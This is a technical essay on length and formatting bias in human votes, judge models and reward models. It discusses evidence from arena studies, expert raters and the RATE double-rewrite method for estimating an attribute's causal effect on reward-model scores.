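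Their data contain such a case. When they had GPT-4 write to different word limits, its win rate rose with length, reaching 71.2% at an average of 708 words. At 913 words entropy was higher still, but the win rate fell to 67.0%. The researchers suggest that very long responses become less desirable, for example because they are less consistent. This explanation is plausible, but it needs evidence other than the win rate it is meant to explain.

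The requests for brevity and detail, like those Dubois and colleagues used, changed length and information together. A judge that rewarded only information and one that rewarded long, varied text would both have favored the detailed responses.

### What happened when people voted

Hu and colleagues also built AdapAlpaca, a length-matched version of AlpacaEval. GPT-4 wrote five reference answers to each instruction, one of up to 200 words, one of 200 to 400, and so on up to 1,000. AdapAlpaca compares each response with the reference in the same length range. The judge sees two answers of roughly similar length, so the method doesn't need to extrapolate from a regression line.

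They then asked 25 people who work in technology and know language models well to vote on the same comparisons. The table gives win rates for GPT-4 under three of the prompts.

| Prompt | People, ordinary opponent | Judge, ordinary opponent | Judge, length-controlled | People, matched length | Judge, matched length |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Be concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% | 29.6% | 28.4% |
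| Be detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% | 56.0% | 55.4% |
| Combined prompt | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% | 58.9% | 57.8% |

The GPT-4 judge's win rates were fairly close to those from these 25 people, within about five points against the ordinary opponent and about one point at matched length. Going from concise to detailed answers raised the win rate by 51 points with people and by 50 with the judge. These people therefore gave length about as much weight as GPT-4 did, although AlpacaEval's closer match with Chatbot Arena after length control had suggested that judge models give it more weight than people do.

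Hu and colleagues criticise length-controlled win rates for being far from human win rates. For the combined prompt, people preferred the new answers two times in three, while the length-controlled win rate was 49.4%, which implies no improvement. This comparison is unfair as it stands, because length control is meant to estimate the win rate if the answers were equally long, so it shouldn't reproduce votes on answers of unequal length.

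The human votes at matched length are a better test, and length control doesn't do very well on it either. For the detailed answers it is close, giving 54.1% where people gave 56.0%, but for the combined prompt it is 9.5 points too low. For Llama 3 70B with the combined prompt, it gives 42.6%, where people at matched length gave 51.6%. In both combined-prompt cases, the regression removed more than matching the lengths did. It made the opposite error with Llama's concise answers, giving them 25.7% where people gave them 7.2%.

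Matching answers on length cut people's preference for the combined prompt by about half. Its answers' win rate was 16.7 points above an even split against the ordinary opponent, and 8.9 points above at matched length. Length can't easily explain the preference that remained. The rest might have come from useful information that shorter answers had no room for, or from the impression that a long answer makes, and votes on these pairs can't separate the two.

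Matching lengths also has practical limits. The bands are wide enough to pair a 210-word response with a 390-word reference, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that writing to a set length can alter an answer's quality. Matching also leaves differences in tone, formatting and wording. *A Shortcut Audit of Emotion-Description Preference Evaluation* (a 2026 study of AI-written descriptions of emotion) found that a rule based on how often each system had won before agreed with human labels on 66% of pairs without reading the descriptions. On pairs of similar length, the rule still did as well as trained judge models. This means that matching lengths had left most of the predictable differences in place, though these needn't be style bias, since some systems may write better descriptions.

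Matching is still useful for checking whether a claimed improvement comes only from extra length. The open TÜLU 2 models come with and without direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. For the 70-billion-parameter version, this training made answers longer and raised the win rate by 8.3 points on ordinary AlpacaEval. The gain was 7.0 points on AdapAlpaca, so most of it remained when the compared answers were similar in length.

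### What the French votes show

*What Wins a Vote?*, the largest recent study of ordinary users, ranks 116 models from 137,293 decisive votes. The researchers measured only the text each model had written by the time the user voted. They fitted three kinds of regression, all of which control for the model that wrote the answer. The figures below show how much the odds of winning increase with each additional standard deviation of a feature.

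| Feature | On its own | With other formatting | With length and language too |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Bold | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headings | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |

Between two otherwise equal answers, the one with more bold type would win about 56 votes in 100 by the first figure and about 53 by the last. The last regression uses a somewhat smaller set of votes, but bold type had an effect of +20.4% on that same set when the regression included only formatting, so the smaller set doesn't explain the drop. Length itself added 8.3% to the odds.

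Although the coefficients are small, the adjustment changed many models' ranks. Controlling for formatting alone took Mistral Large from 3rd to 24th place and GPT-5.3 from 45th to 27th. With the full set of controls, 36 of the 116 models moved by at least ten ranks. These rank changes make the adjustment look larger than it is because many models have similar ratings. The raw and formatting-controlled ratings imply different winners in only 5.3% of the battles, so the choice of ranking doesn't matter for most pairs of models.

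#### Where bold type works

If voters like bold type because it looks thorough, it should help on nearly any task, but if they like it because it helps them find information, it should help most where there is information to find. The figures by task slightly favor the second explanation. Bold type raised the odds of winning by 38.9% for advice, 34.7% for summaries and 26.7% for explanations, but by only 15.1% for writing. For translation, where bold type has no obvious use, the estimate was −11.8%, but its interval includes zero and only 2,451 votes were on translation. The task labels are also rough, so this pattern is weak evidence at most.

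The pattern is clearer in conversations of several turns. With all the controls in place, bold type raised the odds by 15.8% when users voted after one exchange, but by only 3.1% when they had continued the conversation. The effect of length fell much less, from 10.9% to 7.7%, and that difference could easily be due to chance. Bold type may create a first impression that fades once voters have seen how a model handles a follow-up question. The researchers prefer an explanation from the work on signalling, in which bold type helps people see an answer's priorities and helps most when they have little else to judge by. Users also choose whether to continue, so the two groups of votes may come from different people with different needs.

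#### Do adjusted rankings track ability better?

On Compar:IA's public leaderboard in July 2026, switching on style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th. This shift supports the correction only if we already believe that GPT-5.3 is the stronger model, so the researchers compared the rankings with seven benchmarks that test ability without using arena votes.

Controlling for formatting lowered the correlation with all seven measures. The correlation with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure that covered 38 of the models, fell from 0.717 to 0.703. The correlation with LiveBench, based on 17 models, fell from 0.419 to 0.277. Every 95% interval for the change included zero, and the one for FrontierMath ended exactly at zero. The full set of controls lowered six of the seven correlations, but every interval again included zero.

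The correlations fell on all seven benchmarks, but the seven results aren't independent. The benchmarks test overlapping sets of models against the same two rankings, so one unusual model could lower several correlations at once. The falls are therefore weaker evidence than seven independent results, which would all go the same way only 1 time in 64 if rises and falls were equally likely. The comparison with the Epoch index includes neither GPT-5.3 nor Mistral Medium, so it can't confirm or refute the largest moves.

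Even a decisive fall in the correlation wouldn't have proved that formatting is part of quality. The developers of capable models may also train them to format heavily. Formatting would then help predict which models are capable, so adjusting for it would weaken the correlation even if it didn't help readers. A decisive rise would have been ambiguous too, because these benchmarks mostly check whether a model can solve a hard problem and give no credit for making the answer easy to follow.

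The researchers leave both explanations open. Style control removes a bias if presentation sways voters independently of content, but it removes quality if better models produce clearer structure as part of a better answer. Further checks were also inconclusive. Models that format more have higher raw ratings, with a correlation of 0.60, but both explanations predict that. The models that format most also lose most from the adjustment, which shows only that the regression worked as designed.

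One recommendation is to publish the raw ranking beside adjusted rankings specified in advance. If a model's raw and adjusted positions differ widely, readers can see that its place depends on how they want to treat style. This is sound advice for an arena, but someone who has to choose one model must still decide whether their own users would benefit from the style.

### Experts and crowds

If style sways people mainly when they aren't paying attention, careful experts should respond to it less. Wang and colleagues found some evidence that they do. They trained a reward model, WorldPM, on about 15 million pairs of replies from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, using users' votes as the preferences. They then tested how well its scores predicted three other sets of preferences, before and after adding Chatbot Arena's four style features to the prediction. Controlling for style made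 little difference for HelpSteer2, which trained annotators had labelled under guidelines, but a substantial difference for votes from Chatbot Arena and labels from GPT-4.

This is consistent with quick votes being more sensitive to style, but it isn't conclusive. The test measures how much style features improve a prediction that already uses WorldPM's score. If that score already reflects style about as much as the experts' preferences do, the style features will add nothing, even though the experts care about style. The three datasets also contain different questions and answers, so the gap may not come from the people who labelled them.

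Wang and colleagues also give examples of Arena voters choosing wrong answers. In one, a user asked whether, for all integers, $a+c$ must divide $b+d$ whenever $a$ divides $b$ and $c$ divides $d$. This is false, because 2 divides 4 and 3 divides 9, but 5 doesn't divide 13. The voter chose a confident "proof" of the statement over an answer that gave this counterexample. In another, the user wanted a short script and voted for one that wouldn't run. The wrong answer was shorter in both cases, so controlling for length would have given it slightly more credit.

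The evidence for length bias is stronger in reward models than in people. Early in its training, WorldPM picked the reply people preferred 82% of the time when that reply was the longer one, but only 57% of the time when it was the shorter one. Its scores were also more closely related to length than the human votes were. Both problems shrank with more training data. A reward model can therefore exaggerate a preference that was mild in the votes it learned from.

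*MedArena* also tests expert opinion, because only clinicians can vote there and they take a median of 55 seconds over each pair. The preferred responses were longer, with a median of 4,386 characters against 3,804. Length was no longer statistically significant when the researchers put all their style features in one regression, but the estimate is too imprecise to support their conclusion that length contributes little to how clinicians judge quality. The coefficient was 0.118, with an interval from −0.073 to 0.322, which includes both zero and the 0.249 that LMSYS found on Chatbot Arena. With 1,571 votes, the study was too small to show whether clinicians respond to length differently from Chatbot Arena's ordinary visitors.

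Formatting mattered to the clinicians. The coefficient was 0.631 for bold type and −0.399 for lists, but these separate estimates are suspect because the counting rules treat some bold phrases as list items. The overall ranking changed little, with a correlation of 0.96 between the ratings before and after adjusting for style. It is less clear which model ranks first after the adjustment, because the article puts Gemini 2.5 Pro first, while its supplementary table omits that model and puts GPT-4o first.

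Even when experts pick the better answer, its style may have helped them recognise it. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), lawyers compared legal documents that Claude Opus 4.6 had written at three intended levels of quality. The lawyers chose the document of higher intended quality 66.9% of the time. But the researchers warn that raters can agree with one another while relying on surface cues only loosely related to quality.

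Experts may also be the wrong standard for other readers. An expert already knows which parts of an answer matter, while a beginner may need headings and bold type to find them. *Code for meta-analysis* (Richter, 2019) describes a meta-analysis of signals linking text and pictures, in which learners with little prior knowledge benefited most. Schneider and colleagues found no such difference, so the question is open. If beginners do benefit more, experts who ignore formatting and ordinary voters who reward it could both be right.

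### Results that would tell them apart

Two kinds of experiment could separate bias from quality, one by changing length and content separately and the other by measuring something besides preference.

For length, the experiment needs a short version of each answer, a padded version that says the same thing in more words, and a fuller version that is as long as the padded one but adds relevant content. Suppose the fuller version beats the short one in 60% of votes, while the padded version beats it in 52%. In log-odds, these advantages are 0.41 and 0.08, so about a fifth of the fuller version's advantage comes from length without new content. An adjustment for impression should then subtract 0.08, because subtracting the full 0.41 would remove mostly quality.

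The experiment depends on the quality of the padding. If readers notice and resent the padding, the padded version will lose votes that a naturally wordy answer would have kept, and the experiment will understate the importance of impression. If the padding clarifies a difficult point, the experiment will overstate it. These risks are one reason to use several kinds of padding and to have people check the versions before anyone votes.

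Comparing votes on the same words with and without markup would show whether voters like formatting, but they might like it because it helps them. A study would also need to measure how well people do with the answer. One group could vote on the two versions of the radiator instructions while other people, each randomly assigned one version, use it to try to bleed a radiator.

| Voters' choice | Performance with formatting | What it suggests |
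|---|---|---|
| Prefer formatting | Better | Formatting is part of quality, and style control removes it |
| Prefer formatting | No different | The preference reflects taste or impression |
| Prefer formatting | Worse | Raw votes reward something harmful |
| No preference | Better | Raw votes undervalue formatting |

In the second case the experimenter should also measure time and effort, because people who finish equally well but twice as fast have still benefited. A user may also reasonably prefer an answer that is more pleasant to read. For factual questions, the equivalent measurement is whether people can tell correct claims from wrong ones. If formatting raises their confidence in both equally, as longer explanations can, the extra votes are poor evidence of quality.

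An easier test would be to ask some voters to check the answers before choosing. If their preference for style shrinks, part of the ordinary preference came from haste. If it doesn't, that is weaker evidence that style makes answers more useful, because careful readers can also prefer neat answers that are no more useful. Another test, suggested by the French study, would be to add or remove formatting at random in both short and long conversations. A larger effect after a single exchange would support the signalling explanation, but a fading first impression would explain it equally well unless the experiment also measured what readers understood.

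## Estimating one attribute's effect on a reward model by rewriting responses

Experiments on voters are slow because every change to an answer needs a new round of votes. Experiments on a reward model are much easier because an analyst can score the numbered radiator instructions, remove the numbering, and score them again. The model's second score doesn't depend on its first, whereas a person who judged both versions would remember the steps from the first.

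A vote log never records how the same response would have fared both with and without an attribute, but a reward model can score both versions. Analysts studying length, for example, then don't have to assume that it varies as if at random among similar answers, or specify the shape of its effect. They do need a version of the response that lacks the attribute and is otherwise the same.

The result applies only to the reward model. If numbering adds 0.3 points to the score, comparing the two scores doesn't reveal whether the reward model has learned a preference that people have or is exaggerating one.

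### Comparing responses that already exist

The cheapest method involves no rewriting. The analyst labels each response $y^i$ with $w^i=1$ if it has the attribute and $w^i=0$ if it doesn't, and then subtracts one average reward from the other:

$$\hat\tau_{\text{naive}}=\frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i:\,w^i=1}r_0^i-\frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i:\,w^i=0}r_0^i.$$

Here $r_0^i$ is the reward for response $i$ as it stands, $n_1$ counts the responses that have the attribute, and $n_0$ counts the rest.

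Reber and colleagues call this the naive estimator because it measures an association, however much data it uses. For example, if the negative responses in a dataset contain more typos, positive sentiment will seem to raise the reward even if it has no effect.

### Rewriting once

A language model can supply the missing version. Reber and colleagues had GPT-4o make each answer longer or shorter, or more positive or negative, and told it to change nothing else. If $r_1^i$ is the reward for response $i$ after a rewrite that reverses the attribute, the single-rewrite difference is

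$$\tilde\delta^i=\begin{cases}r_0^i-r_1^i & \text{if } w^i=1,\\ r_1^i-r_0^i & \text{if } w^i=0.\end{cases}$$

Both lines subtract the score without the attribute from the score with it. The average over all responses estimates the ATE, and the averages within the two groups estimate the ATT and ATU.

GPT-4o changes more than it is told to change. For example, it nearly always corrects typos, regardless of the instruction. Each pair therefore contains one text that GPT-4o has tidied and one that it hasn't, so the difference in reward includes the effect of the tidying.

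Suppose the attribute raises the score by 0.1 points and the tidying that comes with a rewrite raises it by 0.3. If a response has the attribute, the rewrite removes it but also tidies the text, so the estimated effect of the attribute is 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2. If a response lacks the attribute, the rewrite adds it and tidies the text, so the estimate is 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4. The average over all responses is right only if the two errors cancel, which they won't if one group is larger or untidier than the other.

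### Rewriting twice

The solution in RATE, which stands for Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators, is to tidy both texts. GPT-4o rewrites the response to change the attribute, then rewrites the result to change it back. The analyst compares the two rewrites and leaves the original's score out. With $r_2^i$ as the reward after the second rewrite, the difference is

$$\delta^i=\begin{cases}r_2^i-r_1^i & \text{if } w^i=1,\\ r_1^i-r_2^i & \text{if } w^i=0.\end{cases}$$

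The whole algorithm is short:

1. Label every response in the dataset with $w^i$.
2. Rewrite each response to the opposite value of the attribute.
3. Rewrite the result back to the original value.
4. Score both rewrites with the reward model and compute $\delta^i$.
5. Average $\delta^i$ over the responses that had the attribute to estimate the ATT, and over those that lacked it to estimate the ATU.
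6. Combine the two in proportion to the size of the groups:

$$\widehat{\text{ATE}}=\frac{n_1}{n_0+n_1}\widehat{\text{ATT}}+\frac{n_0}{n_0+n_1}\widehat{\text{ATU}}.$$

Reber and colleagues spent about $60 rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice, or a quarter of a cent per review. Most audits can therefore afford the second rewrite.

One of their examples uses a deliberately silly attribute, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They misspelled 30% of the words in the reviews that started with a vowel and left the other reviews unchanged. One review began "It wsa great to see". GPT-4o removed the opening vowel by starting the review at "Great", and also corrected the spelling. When it restored the vowel, the spelling stayed correct.

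| Version | Starts with a vowel | Typos | Reward |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Original | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | No | No | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | Yes | No | −5.6 |

The single-rewrite estimate is −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, which looks like a heavy penalty for opening vowels. RATE's estimate is −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0.

Another review had no typos and began "My girlfriend". GPT-4o changed this to "An ex-girlfriend" in the first rewrite and "My ex-girlfriend" in the second. The original scored −5.2, the first rewrite −5.2 and the second −5.1, so the single-rewrite estimate is 0 and RATE's is −0.1. RATE compares the two rewrites, and the girlfriend is an ex in both, so this unrequested change can't explain the difference between their scores. If these two reviews were the whole dataset, the naive estimate would be −2.4, the single-rewrite ATE −1.0 and RATE's ATE −0.05.

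### Why the errors cancel

Reber and colleagues divide everything about a response into the target attribute $W$, the features $Z$ that rewriting never changes, such as the topic, and the features $\xi$ that it may change by accident, such as the spelling. They then make two assumptions:

1. The off-target changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. Whether GPT-4o adds the attribute or removes it, the new $\xi$ comes from the same probability distribution.
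2. The off-target features make a separate, additive contribution to the reward:

$$R=R_{W,Z}(x,W,Z)+R_\xi(x,\xi).$$

Take a response that has the attribute, and let $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$ be its off-target features after one rewrite and after two. RATE's difference is

$$\big[R_{W,Z}(x,1,Z)+R_\xi(x,\xi_2)\big]-\big[R_{W,Z}(x,0,Z)+R_\xi(x,\xi_1)\big].$$

Because $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$ come from the same distribution, the two $R_\xi$ terms have the same average and cancel, leaving $R_{W,Z}(x,1,Z)-R_{W,Z}(x,0,Z)$. This is also the true effect on the original response, because additivity means that its typos would lower the reward by the same amount with or without the attribute. The argument for responses that lack the attribute is the same with the signs reversed.

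The errors cancel only on average. GPT-4o may miss a typo in one rewrite and fix it in the next, so a single $\delta^i$ is unreliable. Reber and colleagues prove that the three averaged estimates are unbiased if rewards are bounded and the responses are independent draws from a population that includes responses with and without the attribute. Under the same conditions, the typical error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many responses. They present their assumptions as sufficient rather than necessary, since they wanted to show that imperfect rewrites can give a correct answer.

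#### If the reward isn't additive

When additivity fails, RATE still estimates something useful, the attribute's effect in text that GPT-4o has already rewritten, as long as the off-target changes are the same in both directions. Suppose a list adds 0.5 to the reward of a sloppy answer, by helping to organize it, but only 0.1 to that of a polished one. RATE's estimate will be 0.1 even if every answer in the dataset is sloppy, because GPT-4o's rewrites are polished. That is the wrong number for a study of forum posts, but it may be the better one for a reward model that will train a chatbot, because chatbots already write polished text.

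#### If the changes depend on the direction

RATE fails more seriously if making a response more formal also makes it longer, and making it less formal shortens it again. The change in length won't cancel, so RATE's estimate of the reward for formality will include the reward for length. A third or fourth rewrite wouldn't help, because each would change the length along with the formality.

The assumption also fails if the second rewrite continues a change that the first one began. Suppose typos lower a response's score by 2.0 points and each rewrite removes 90% of those that remain. The penalty falls to 0.2 after one rewrite and 0.02 after two. The estimated ATT is then 0.18 too high, because the twice-rewritten text has the attribute, and the estimated ATU is 0.18 too low, because the twice-rewritten text lacks it. If the two groups are equal in size and equally misspelled, the errors cancel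 in the ATE. The ATE is therefore more robust to this problem than the ATT or ATU, and a gap between those two may partly reflect the number of rewrites.

### Tests with a known answer

Reber and colleagues compared RATE with the alternatives in cases where they knew roughly what the effect should be. They began with the effect of starting a review with a vowel, which should make no difference to the score from FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, an openly available reward model. In IMDB film reviews that started with a vowel, they varied the share of misspelled words. As that share rose, the naive and single-rewrite estimates of the vowel's effect became increasingly negative, but RATE's stayed near zero.

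Reber and colleagues also replaced the reward model with DistilBERT, a small language model trained to classify text as positive or negative. Making a film review longer should have little effect on how it is classified. From about 9,000 reviews, they built 11 datasets in which length was increasingly correlated with sentiment. In the first, half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones were long. In the last, all the positive reviews were long and all the negative ones were short, so the naive estimator was comparing positive reviews with negative ones.

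The naive estimate varied widely across the datasets, while RATE's stayed near zero. The single-rewrite estimate was also near zero but drifted downward. Perhaps rewriting made each review's sentiment clearer. In the last dataset, that would raise the scores of the shortened positive reviews and lower those of the lengthened negative ones, and both changes would make length look harmful.

A further test used 5,148 responses from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses for helpfulness, complexity and other qualities. Nobody knows how much helpfulness should add to the score from ArmoRM, another open reward model, but the answer shouldn't depend on how the data are sampled. When Reber and colleagues changed the sampling so that helpful responses were increasingly complex on average, the naive estimate grew. Both rewriting methods gave nearly constant estimates, and RATE's varied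 less.

Reber and colleagues suggest using this kind of resampling to check whether the rewriting errors cancel. It works well for errors that depend on the original responses, such as typos in one group, but it can't detect a change that always accompanies the attribute. If every formal rewrite gains 40 words and every informal one loses 40, RATE will give the same wrong estimate in all 11 datasets. The vowel test is stronger because the true effect is known to be about zero, but the true effect is rarely known for attributes that people want to audit.

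### Is length bias an artefact?

The methods also disagree substantially on real reward models. Reber and colleagues estimated the effects of four attributes, in standard deviations, on the scores of several models that were among the best on the RewardBench benchmark. They used texts from IMDB, HelpSteer and ELI5, a collection of answers from a forum for simple explanations. The naive estimates were much larger than RATE's for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller for sentiment.

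They conclude that the length bias reported in reward models may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluation. The paper's appendix lists ArmoRM's scores for eight randomly chosen ELI5 answers, and their averages make the pattern easy to see:

| Original answer | Score of original | Score of rewrite | Score of rewrite of the rewrite |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Short (4 answers) | 0.109 | 0.138 | 0.134 |
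| Long (4 answers) | 0.123 | 0.114 | 0.114 |

The long originals score 0.014 higher than the short ones, which is the naive estimate. The single-rewrite estimate is 0.029 for the short answers and 0.009 for the long ones, averaging 0.019. RATE's estimates are 0.004 and 0.000, averaging 0.002. Eight answers are far too few to measure the effect, but they show how the single-rewrite estimate can go wrong. The short originals included careless posts without capital letters, and GPT-4o cleaned these up while making them longer. When it shortened them again, they kept nearly all of the gain in score.

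The company NCSOFT built one of the reward models to fix several biases it saw in FsfairX, including a bias towards length. RATE suggests that the new model reduced the length bias by less than the naive comparison indicates, and that it may have started to penalise complexity. A developer who relied on the naive comparison could have missed this side effect.

The scope of the conclusion about length depends on what GPT-4o added. In one full example, the question is why shaking your limbs after a stretch feels good. The longer version gives the same explanation in more words, spelling out that opposing muscles create tension. RATE's small estimates therefore suggest that padding has little effect on these reward models' scores, but they don't show that the same is true of added facts.

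The long answers in the table also support this. Shortening an answer can remove details that GPT-4o cannot recover when it lengthens the answer again. RATE then compares the short text with an expanded version of it rather than with the fuller original. This may be why the long answers never got back to 0.123, though with four answers it could also be chance.

So the finding fits Hu and colleagues' claim about judge models, that longer responses win because they contain more information. This should reassure someone worried about empty padding, but a chatbot trained on these rewards could still learn to write longer answers, since adding content could get it higher rewards. Reber and colleagues acknowledge that RATE measures the reward model in isolation and doesn't predict how a chatbot trained on it would behave.

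### Showing the same pairs to people

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used RATE's double rewrites to look for a different kind of error, in which a reward model or judge model favors an attribute more than people do. They tested length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, flattery of the user and vagueness. For each attribute, they took GPT-4o's answers to 100 questions and had a language model rewrite each answer to exaggerate the attribute, then rewrite the result to reduce it again. Because every pair started from an ordinary answer, this procedure is the half of RATE's algorithm that estimates the ATU.

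Three people then judged each pair, so a model's choice can be compared with the human majority on the same texts. Four reward models and three judge models disagreed with the majority in 39.4% of cases. The models preferred the more structured version 89.5% of the time, but people usually preferred it too. The reward models agreed with people more on structure than on any other attribute, with about 15% disagreement. On jargon and vagueness, they disagreed with people more than half the time.

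For length, the models chose the wordier version 60.1% of the time. This can be consistent with Reber and colleagues' finding that length has a small effect, because Bharadwaj and colleagues counted how often the longer version won, whereas RATE averages the size of the difference. If the longer version scores 0.02 points higher in 60 pairs and 0.03 points lower in the other 40, it wins 60% of the time but has an average effect of zero. With only 100 questions, the margin of error for a single model is also about ten percentage points.

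The treatments may also differ. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the longer versions as padded with redundant phrases, but their published example, a wordy answer about exercise, adds jogging, cycling, a target of 30 minutes a day and the hormone cortisol. Some of the 60.1% could therefore be a preference for detail. Even so, the judge models differed from people more on length than on most of the other attributes, which is a reason not to dismiss length bias based on RATE's estimates alone.

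### Other ways to handle an imperfect rewrite

Besides rewriting twice, researchers can separate an attribute's effect from the side effects of editing by comparing the edit with a neutral paraphrase, as Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) propose in *Compared to What?*. They studied language models' answers rather than reward models' scores. On 919 medical questions, DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time when they changed the patient's gender and 14.1% of the time when they only reworded a sentence, so the first figure is almost no evidence of sensitivity to gender. They also reanalysed a study that had reported effects of patients' gender and writing style, and only 5 of 120 tests remained significant.

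A paraphrase could replace RATE's second rewrite. GPT-4o would make two separate rewrites of the original, one that changes the attribute and one that rewords the text but keeps the attribute. Both texts would then be one rewrite away from the original, so the second rewrite couldn't add to the changes made by the first. For length, this design would also measure a different effect, because a reworded long answer keeps its details, and comparing it with a shortened version would include the effect of losing them.

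How much a baseline matters depends on the measure. RATE averages positive and negative differences, so random effects of rewording tend to cancel. *DynaCF* (2026) instead edits the preferred response and measures a reward model's sensitivity to style as the absolute change in the score gap between the preferred and rejected responses. Absolute changes can't cancel, so a reward model that reacts slightly to any rewording will look sensitive to style. The method also assigns a sensitivity of zero when no valid edit is available, which treats a missing measurement as evidence that style had no effect.

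One could also reject bad rewrites instead of averaging over their errors. *VoirDire* (2026), which applies the idea to judge models, tells the rewriter to remove only redundancy and filler and to keep every fact, number, name and claim. It then accepts only pairs that meet preset limits on what may change. Such a filter can catch changes that depend on the direction of the rewrite, which RATE can't cancel. It catches only the changes it tests for, but RATE can remove the effect of side changes nobody thought of, so it makes sense to use both.

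A statistical approach is to measure the off-target differences and adjust for them. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues, 2026) does this with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning and wording. A good embedding also encodes whether the text has the attribute, so texts with the attribute and texts without it have no comparable embeddings, a problem called lack of overlap. The method therefore removes the information about the attribute from the embedding before adjusting for the rest.

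In their simulations, this was much more accurate than adjusting for the full embedding. But it doesn't help when formal rewrites are always longer. Removing everything that predicts formality from the embedding also removes the difference in length, so the estimated effect of formality would still include the reward for length.

### Choosing the attributes

All of these methods measure only attributes that someone has already thought to test. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) criticises RATE and similar methods for this, arguing that broad attributes such as complexity may be too coarse to describe what a reward model responds to. It also objects that these methods need new rewrites for every response one wants to explain. This second objection matters little for RATE's usual purpose, estimating one average over a dataset, but it would matter for explaining thousands of individual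 scores.

Their alternative trains a language model to read a higher-scoring and a lower-scoring response and name behaviors that might explain the gap. A suggestion passes if adding the behavior to the lower-scoring response raises its reward and removing it from the higher-scoring response lowers its reward. For FsfairX, suggestions from the best version of their explainer passed 48% of the time, compared with 36% for suggestions from GPT-4o. Since more than half of the best explainer's suggestions failed, a plausible explanation for why one response outscored another may still be wrong.

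These are single rewrites, so the kind of tidying GPT-4o does could affect them. If any rewriting raises the reward, additions will succeed too often and removals too rarely. Additions did succeed more often than removals in 21 of the 24 comparisons that He and colleagues report, although low-scoring responses may have more room to improve. Requiring both edits to succeed is sensible, because a rewrite that only tidied the text would raise the reward in both directions. However, a behavior will also fail the test if its real effect is smaller than the effect of tidying.

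Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, use a language model to propose and repeatedly refine hypotheses about biases. They found that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, often favors responses with redundant spacing and responses with made-up content. The Skywork family is more current than the models in RATE's experiments, and *One Bias After Another* (2026) lists one of its members as the leader on RewardBench 2. Few analysts would have thought to test spacing, but it is easy to study in a controlled comparison because a short program can add or remove the extra spaces without changing any words.

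## Checking that a rewrite changed only the intended attribute

Reber and colleagues told GPT-4o to make an answer longer and change nothing else. It couldn't follow that instruction literally, because an answer's length, unlike its extra spaces, can't change unless its words do. They didn't specify what kind of text to add, so the kind depended on GPT-4o's tendencies and may have varied from one answer to the next.

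### Ways to make an answer longer

Any of these sentences would lengthen the radiator instructions by a similar amount:

| Method | Sentence added after "Hold a cloth under the valve" |
|---|---|
| Repetition | The cloth should be underneath the valve. |
| Padding | This is a step that you won't want to skip. |
| Example | An old tea towel works well. |
| Explanation | The water that drips out can stain a carpet. |
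| New fact | Bleeding can lower the boiler's pressure, so check the gauge afterwards. |

A good reward model might raise the score for the last three but not the first two. "The effect of length" could refer to any of them, or to whatever mixture the rewriter produces.

Epidemiologists have the same problem with body weight. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* quotes Hernán and Taubman's argument that the outcome someone would have had at a body mass index of 20 is too vague to study, because exercise and liposuction could both produce that index but affect mortality differently. *Methods in causal inference. Part 2* makes the same point about "weight loss", which can come from diet, cancer or amputation, and suggests naming a specific exercise routine instead.

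Reber and colleagues point out that changing the instruction in a rewriting experiment changes the attribute being studied. "Restate each point without adding information" and "add two relevant facts" both produce longer answers, but they define different estimands. An estimate therefore isn't interpretable unless the analyst publishes the instruction with it.

*Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* objects that this standard is too strict. If researchers may study only specified interventions, they can no longer call obesity or high cholesterol a cause of death, though such claims have been useful. One could likewise defend the claim that a reward model favors length. An analyst can test whether the vagueness of that claim does any harm by trying several rewrite instructions. If repetition, examples and new facts all raise the score by about the same amount, "longer" is a good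 enough description. If only new facts raise it, a single estimate of length's effect mostly reflects how many facts the rewriter added.

Even a precise instruction fails when the attribute doesn't apply to the text. In HH-RLHF, a collection of chatbot conversations, one response asks whether the user wants folded clothes to be the same size or perfectly square, a question with no clear sentiment. GPT-4o rewrote it to be positive and then negative again, and the final version asked about clothes that were "annoyingly the same size" or "frustratingly square". Reber and colleagues looked for such cases by hand and avoided datasets where they were common.

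### When the second rewrite doesn't undo the first

RATE, Reber and colleagues' double-rewrite method, cancels only side effects that are the same in both directions of rewriting. Shortening an answer tends to remove content and lengthening it tends to add content, so RATE doesn't cancel these changes.

Suppose the extra length of a long answer adds 0.1 points to its score and each fact adds 0.5. GPT-4o shortens a long answer and drops two facts, which lowers the score by 1.1. It then lengthens the result and restores one fact, which raises the score by 0.6. RATE's estimate is the difference between the two rewrites, 0.6, which is six times the effect of length alone.

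An obvious check is to compare the original's score with the score after both rewrites. If GPT-4o changed only the intended attribute, the second rewrite should bring the score back to where it started. Reber and colleagues made this comparison for sentiment in HH-RLHF and found that the distribution of scores had shifted, so the rewrites had changed something else. But a match wouldn't have proved that the rewrites were clean:

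| Facts restored by lengthening | RATE's estimate of the length effect | Original score minus final score |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 0.0 |

The original and final scores agree perfectly when RATE's estimate is furthest from the truth, and disagree most when it is exactly right.

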